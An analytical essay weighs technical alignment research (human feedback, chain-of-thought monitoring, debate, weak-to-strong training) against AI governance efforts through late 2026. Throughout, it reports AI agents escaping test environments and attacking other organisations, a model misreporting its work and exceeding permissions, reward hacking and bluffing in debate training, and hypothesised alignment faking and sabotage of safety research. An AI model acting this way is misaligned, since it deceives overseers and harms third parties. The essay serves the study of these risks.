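In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train language models to follow their users' intentions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team a year later, it said that human feedback relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

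Developers have since handed much of the judging to AI. They write down how a model should behave, in a document that OpenAI calls a spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and another AI grades the model's actions against it. Pachocki says this can be very effective in the average case, but it can also be brittle because it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers and how well the model extends what it learned to others. He gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of scope and went against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere.

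Developers can also shape a model through the text it learns from, for example by including many stories of an AI that behaves well. Pachocki thinks this approach has a different weakness. If the developer then trains the model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to use its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes something like this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

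Training against deception has produced large improvements on tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on two models they had trained to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. On a wide set of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or withholding important information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

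A year later, OpenAI reported progress and a failure in the same month. On 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and was the first model to benefit from some important advances the company had long been working on.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking.

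GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone than earlier models to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to find the right balance between an agent that stays within its permitted scope and one that pushes through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This looks like a clear case of the conflict that Jha and colleagues describe.

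Both sides can cite the episode. OpenAI's tests found the problem before any customer did, and the company gave up a launch as a result, as supporters of testing would hope. But the gains in GPT-6 Astra didn't reliably carry over to its immediate successor, and a test only catches misbehaviour that occurs during the test. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Pachocki calls that kind of reinforcement learning brittle.

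A release test also doesn't protect against harm that models cause before release. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard when it releases them to users, Rai reports. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and had not been released. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

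Training on feedback and written principles reaches step 4, higher than any other programme. Pachocki calls training against a spec or constitution a core part of how companies make modern assistants. The evidence for training specifically against deception is weaker. The method works on tests, but the record of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers can't yet rely on the result.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

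Since neither good answers nor good training guarantees that a model has good intentions, OpenAI has put much of its hope in monitoring how models reason. It tries to train its reasoning models, which rely on a written chain of thought, on the quality of the final result and not on the reasoning itself. The models then have no direct incentive from training to hide bad intentions in their reasoning, which people or other AI systems can read.

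Pachocki calls this OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works. He says the company recognized its potential while developing reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. He says the more important reason was to avoid pressure to clean up the reasoning.

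Monitoring a model's written reasoning was never meant to catch bad tendencies that need no such reasoning. But much of the improvement in recent models has come from written reasoning, so monitoring it let overseers watch the fastest-growing part of the models' abilities. OpenAI used the method to study how its models applied what they had learned to new situations.

Other researchers were more cautious. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that language models "don't always say what they think" and may systematically misrepresent the reasons for their behaviour. Its researchers also warned that when one AI monitors another, the monitor might fail mainly when the other model is behaving maliciously.

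In September 2026 Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers need to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. The models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and influencing it, and can do much more without writing anything out. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far the method has weakened or how quickly.

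He doesn't think the decline is necessarily permanent. OpenAI is looking for ways to make the reasoning easier to monitor again, and hopes to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. But he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

Monitoring of written reasoning reaches step 3, and it has changed how at least one leading developer trains its models, since OpenAI has a rule against supervising the reasoning. But monitoring is becoming less effective as the models change, which counts against the argument that technical findings last because, unlike laws, they can't be repealed.

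### How far ambition excuses a missed target

This record can make alignment research look worse than it is. Models are far more usable than those of 2022, and developers test them much more thoroughly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers wrote that leading models generally behaved well even on prompts unlike those in training. They thought the existing measurements of alignment, though fairly superficial, were good enough to conclude that the chatbots of the time were safe. MIRI gives the field much less credit, saying in its 2024 strategy update that researchers have mostly worked on side issues or assumed the core difficulties away.

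Anthropic's researchers also wrote that AI systems didn't yet pose catastrophic risks mainly because they lacked many of the necessary abilities. The researchers hoped to rely on alignment later. That reassurance weakened in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which its safety framework treats as especially dangerous. OpenAI moved the model to more secure research environments.

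Some of the missed targets are excusable because they were ambitious. OpenAI called its 2023 goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success wasn't guaranteed. MIRI had always thought its own goal difficult but possible. A team that gets only halfway to aligning superintelligence could still do more good than one that reaches an easier target, and it would be a mistake to discourage people from trying.

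But anyone who makes this defence accepts that success was unlikely, and the argument for preferring technical work depends on research having good odds of achieving the hard goal. An international halt to AI development is also extremely ambitious, and its advocates could make the same defence.

The programmes that got furthest up the scale also helped companies make products. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to general AI progress. Human feedback was key to training the early assistants, and monitoring written reasoning became possible because OpenAI had built reasoning models. That fits Green-Lowe's view that industry takes up useful technical ideas quickly. MIRI's theory and the Superalignment team were aimed at problems that no product yet had, and neither got a method into use. The sample is small, and interpretability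 falls somewhere in between, but the pattern suggests that success on current products is a poor guide to the chances of success on superhuman systems.

Pachocki wants increasingly automated researchers to work on alignment and monitoring, but he also wants developers to slow down when their confidence in safety is too low. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He thinks those standards should eventually be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

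## Whether methods will hold for superhuman systems

Success on current models is weak evidence that a method will transfer to superhuman ones, mainly because people can still check what current models do and correct what goes wrong. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers hadn't yet met a model whose work they couldn't check. Reviewers wanted an AI's help with some records of what models did, but only because the records were long, and a person could still understand each part.

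A capable system may also behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw a mild form of this in 2025. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, so their scores may have overstated how safe they were.

Some failures would show only when it was too late to correct them. A takeover is the obvious case, but Hubinger worries about an earlier point of no return. Companies will very probably use each model to help design the next, so a misaligned model too weak to take over could align its successor with its own aims and leave the takeover to it. Hubinger thinks the model could sabotage safety research simply by flipping the sign of some experimental results, which might leave little trace in its written reasoning.

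### Debate between AIs

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people, or weaker AI systems that people trust, to supervise more capable systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of the best-known methods. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards one side as much as it penalises the other. A judge who couldn't follow a long argument might still be able to check the one step the opponent attacked.

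"AI Safety via Debate" supports the use of debate with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can directly settle questions in NP, a class where correct solutions are quick to check. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. The argument assumes perfect play, but real judges and debaters make mistakes. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince a simple image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

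Later experiments with language models gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question unaided. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic tasks only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the pairings where debate failed, judges checked far less once a critic had spoken.

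The best evidence that debate helps during training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge that set its rewards. The judge could solve only about 66 per cent of the problems itself, and the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 per cent of its answers.

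In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic largely made up for it.

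But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers capped its word count. With the weakened judge it often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solver. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in this kind of cheating unless developers restrict the players. They tested only mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They also warn that people supervising a superhuman system might fail in different ways from a small model supervising a larger one with a similar design.

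There is less evidence about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological topics. By design, about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. That is a real gain, but guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

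Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, wasn't statistically significant. AI judges were less consistent than people. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance.

The format of the AIs' exchange may matter as much as the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. The results come from one pair of AI advisers.

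### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Debate is meant to improve supervision. OpenAI's Superalignment team instead asked whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from bad supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a superhuman system.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, inevitably with mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

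$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with perfect supervision} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the large model could reach 90. A student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies its supervisor, mistakes included, has a PGR of zero.

The student models nearly always beat their weaker supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a GPT-4 model trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for staying confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor. On chess puzzles, the share recovered could exceed 40 per cent when the two models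 were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 per cent. Companies use reward models to make this prediction when they train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

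They also gave two reasons why even these figures might be too optimistic. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to copy human mistakes, whereas their large models had no special skill at imitating small ones. Second, their large models had already read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. Nobody has written text that shows superhuman ability, so that ability might be harder to bring out.

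Theoretical work since then gives some support to the second worry. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a strong model can't learn from a weak supervisor without pre-training, the initial stage of learning from a huge body of data. If superhuman abilities come mostly from later reinforcement learning, the 2023 results may be a poor guide to them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and argues that too much training makes the strong model copy the supervisor's errors.

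Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a follow-up that used much smaller models, reports that two researchers spent a week improving the best existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. A group of Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production. If a near-perfect result can fail to transfer between two present-day settings, it is weak evidence about how methods will work on superhuman systems.

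### Hubinger's difficulty scale

Hubinger places the difficulty of alignment on a scale from a graph by his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP. Engineers improved steam engines by building them and fixing what broke. Apollo took an enormous organised effort, with few chances to practise the real thing. P versus NP is a mathematical question that nobody has answered after decades of trying.

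Hubinger takes seriously the possibility that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, because developers have met only the easy versions of the problems that worry him. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

One hard problem is that people lose the ability to check what superhuman systems do. The other, which researchers call inner alignment, is getting a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well in situations nobody checks. In early 2024 he gave odds for three ways this could go catastrophically wrong.

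He estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pre-training alone would produce a dangerous model, and has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent. He estimated a 10 to 15 per cent chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned "persona", one of the many characters a model can imitate from its training text. Developers have seen this happen, but the misaligned personas so far have been easy to spot. He suspects that models that blackmail are partly imitating fictional AIs, and that more capable models will imitate more capable characters, which could hide their aims much better.

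He gave the highest odds, 20 to 25 per cent, to reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards acquiring resources and influence, and could produce a system with long-term goals of its own. That system would have a reason to fake good behaviour in training so that nobody changed its goals. When he wrote, developers had done little of this training.

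These odds are his own judgement. He expects trouble mostly in conditions that had not yet arisen, so the good behaviour of existing models is at most weak evidence against his argument. He hopes to test it with model organisms.

Some readers thought he was too generous to current models. One commenter, replying to his comparison of Claude 3 Opus with a median human, wrote that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance.

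The 2026 attack on Hugging Face mostly fits his description of the easy kind of misalignment, since the evaluation organisation METR could study what the agents had written. According to Großmann, one agent openly noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

### Großmann's three claims

Hubinger thinks alignment is a hard problem that people might solve. Großmann thinks nobody can solve it once and for all.

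Großmann first claims that alignment has no fixed target. People's values conflict and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. The effects of an action can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on a closely related one. This is a good argument against hoping to align AI with human values in general. It is weaker if the aim is only to avoid takeover, because people with very different values can agree that AI systems shouldn't seize control. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets.

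Großmann also claims that alignment wouldn't be enough, because well-behaved systems can still do harm together. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues (2026) with models that Anthropic had trained to follow its constitution. Groups of these models met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. He admits that no such study shows that the individual models were perfectly aligned. If he is right, societies also need other protections, as he concludes, but it doesn't follow that alignment research is a poor investment.

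Agarwal (2026) claims that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, which matters most for whether methods will transfer to superhuman systems. The argument is partly mathematical. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. For systems that can run any computation, Agarwal shows that the question is undecidable, so no procedure can always answer it. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of tests can't generally certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

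These worst-case results rule out a single procedure that works for every possible system, but they don't rule out a proof about one particular system, especially one built to be easy to check. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers regularly write programs they can prove will stop. Großmann himself says the results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and agrees that many uses don't need perfect behaviour.

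He has two better replies. The first is that even rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion, and one failure could spread if the system can copy itself. The second is that the worst case may matter more than in most engineering, because a capable AI with hidden aims might look for situations its overseers can't check.

His remaining evidence concerns particular methods, such as a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. Better methods might overcome failures like that. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a mathematical model of the world with a safety specification and a program that checks the AI against both. Großmann answers that the guarantee would be only as good as the model, and the world is hard to model.

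His case is therefore strong against general guarantees but much weaker against practical confidence in a particular system. The argument for preferring technical work needs only good odds, so it can hold even if his second claim is true. Policy offers no guarantee either. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislatures can delegate power because they can monitor and judge whoever holds it, and that this stops working when the holder is far more capable than they are. He is writing about AI systems with public authority, but a regulator who had to judge a superhuman system's behaviour would face much the same problem.

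### The case for correcting methods along the way

The optimists' main answer is that the move from human to superhuman supervision can be gradual. Garriga-Alonso makes this case most fully in a reply beneath Hubinger's essay. He argues that people can use an aligned model to help align the next, slightly more capable one. The new model will be less capable than the old one for most of its training, so developers can establish its values while the old model can still judge them. He compares this to a proof by induction, with Claude 3 Opus, which he considers aligned, as the starting point.

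He cites several kinds of evidence that the steps work:

- In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people without expertise answered difficult questions better with an AI's help than either did alone.
- Training models against written principles works remarkably well. He takes this as a sign that they learn a clear concept of goodness from human text.
- Probes of models' internal activity detected deception in models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

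He also doubts that training on long tasks will produce ruthless agents. Models reason in ways they learned from human text, and he thinks pushing them out of those habits would take far more reinforcement learning than developers will probably do.

Other optimists rely on similar steps, as Leike does in his plan for a trusted automated researcher. Kenton and colleagues say it is natural for each generation of models to judge the training of the next, and that their experiment with a small judge may be a fair model of the real situation if companies do this.

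The evidence from people working with an AI is weaker than it looks. One commenter pointed out that the people and the AI had different strengths in 2022, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. That would no longer be possible once AI systems were better than people at everything. Another commenter, who had worked on a follow-up study, found that participants often seemed to defer to the model when they were unsure.

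Hubinger agrees that the step-by-step plan is the main hope and has a reasonable chance of working. But he thinks AI progress is a smooth exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, disagreed because the index has risen in a roughly straight line. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially, but Garriga-Alonso compares this to hearing, where each doubling of sound pressure adds about the same amount of loudness. Hubinger replied that AI revenue is also growing exponentially. The commenter seems right about benchmarks, but neither benchmarks nor revenue measures whether an old model can supervise a new one.

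In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. They had systems of different abilities play four oversight games, then used the results to model a chain in which each trusted system oversees a stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. When the chain had to cover a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time with debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in the other three games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These are projections from games, but the rates are far too low for overseeing a system capable of takeover.

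Burns and colleagues tried small steps, training a chain of increasingly large models, each supervising the next. This clearly improved results on chess but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

Optimists such as Garriga-Alonso also expect failures to show before they become catastrophic. A sceptic could answer that models might learn to hide their aims long before they could take over. Researchers could then study only the models that hid badly, and what they learned might not apply to the others. Garriga-Alonso replies that an older model would have plenty of time to examine a suspect one, and he expects sabotage to show up in written reasoning or on probes. He lists developments that would count against his view, including values that drift from one generation to the next and apparently aligned models that produce false safety research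 without leaving a trace.

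## What AI governance has delivered by the same measure

The first premise of the argument for technical work is that governments won't produce adequate binding rules in time. Most of the evidence so far comes from four attempts to restrain frontier developers: California's two bills, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, the developers' own pledges to pause, and an accord that six companies signed at the White House.

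### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and allowed the state attorney general to sue. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

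SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept that bill's protection for whistleblowers and its duty to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped the provisions meant to prevent a disaster, including the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Most of what remains helps the state find out about a disaster.

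That puts SB 1047 at step 2 of the five-step scale and SB 53, which does bind frontier developers, at step 3.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, but the duties remained binding. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them and must keep monitoring them after release.

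The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

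The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It sent more questions in early November.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon why. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

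Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Some newspapers had already called the October requests an investigation, but the Commission had not yet formally opened one.

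Its legal position is also uncertain. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If courts reject both arguments, Europe's rules will have the same gap as California's, which didn't cover the attack either.

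The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European rules are at step 3. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act and are answering the Office's questions, which is a small part of step 4. The first good evidence for the rest would be a developer changing how it tests or contains its models because the Commission made it.

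### Company pledges and the pauses of 2026

The best-known pledge by a frontier developer to pause was in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Frontier developers usually lack such a lead, so that condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing in most situations where a pause would matter.

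Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

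OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

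A sceptic about regulation can reasonably take these pauses as a sign that companies will stop when they see a danger, regardless of their written policies. OpenAI gave up time and then a planned product during an intense commercial race. Its safety framework also had some influence, since evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led the company to tighten its security.

But the pauses came after agents had broken into other people's systems. The companies decided what to stop and when to resume, and no outsider could have made them stop or kept them from resuming. An agent that only looks up a chatbot is also a fairly easy case, because the company could see what had happened. It's much less clear that a developer would stop over an ambiguous warning while a rival was about to overtake it, and Anthropic's revised policy suggests that Anthropic wouldn't promise to.

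Ordinary company practice is also weak. SaferAI, which rates how developers manage risk, gives its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would score 59 per cent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA.

Anthropic's promise to pause reached step 3 and then fell back. The pauses themselves changed what two leading developers did, as step 4 requires, but only temporarily, and no binding rule required them.

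### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September was a response to the same incidents. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed in the one-page document to monitor models in training and in use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have their boards oversee the results. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The accord leaves more of the checking to the companies and the auditors they hire than that scheme does.

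It has had some follow-up. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who works on AI legislation, complained that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

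Clayton seemed open to at least one binding rule, mandatory reporting. To explain why the task force was considering it, he gives an odd example in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* of Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

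On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

The accord is at step 3 because companies have committed to it, but it isn't binding. Whether it reaches step 4 depends on what the auditors can see and whether the companies act on the auditors' findings. If the task force recommends mandatory reporting and Congress agrees, the result would resemble a national SB 53, which would be useful but much weaker than SB 1047.

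### Why sceptics expect little more

The industry these rules would restrain has far more money and access than the people who want the rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, overwhelmingly for companies. Eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Meta budgeted $65 million for super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, to help elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026. In Brussels, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

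States that pass strong AI laws also face opposition from the White House. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. By then Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

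Even a disclosure bill can meet this resistance. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state, and a House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

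Governments can also delay parts of laws already in force. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The delay didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, which weakens the example.

The industry does not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the industry's trade group, the CCIA, had asked him to veto. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of AI bill, and probably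 few of the 131 had much to do with frontier developers. Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring his bill back.

Congress may move in the same direction. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would originally have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the midterms, Trahan released an outline of a version that lets stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and the bill is still at step 2.

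### How much effort has gone into advocacy

Advocates of AI governance reply that its record is poor because the effort has been small. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted the people working full-time or part-time on US AI governance and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers but only 55.75 full-time advocates. If he is roughly right, the equivalent of fewer than 60 people were working full-time to persuade the government of the world's leading AI power.

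He worked from job titles on organisations' websites and on LinkedIn, leaving out government employees, most professors and the ten staff of his own organisation. Some researchers also talk to officials. Even assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy, and does it half as well as professionals, he gets about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. He kept the list private, but others could repeat the count, since he used only public information and compiled it in a few hours. He has an interest in the answer, because most of the big AI safety funders had refused to fund his organisation. Still, an error large enough to reverse the ratio seems unlikely.

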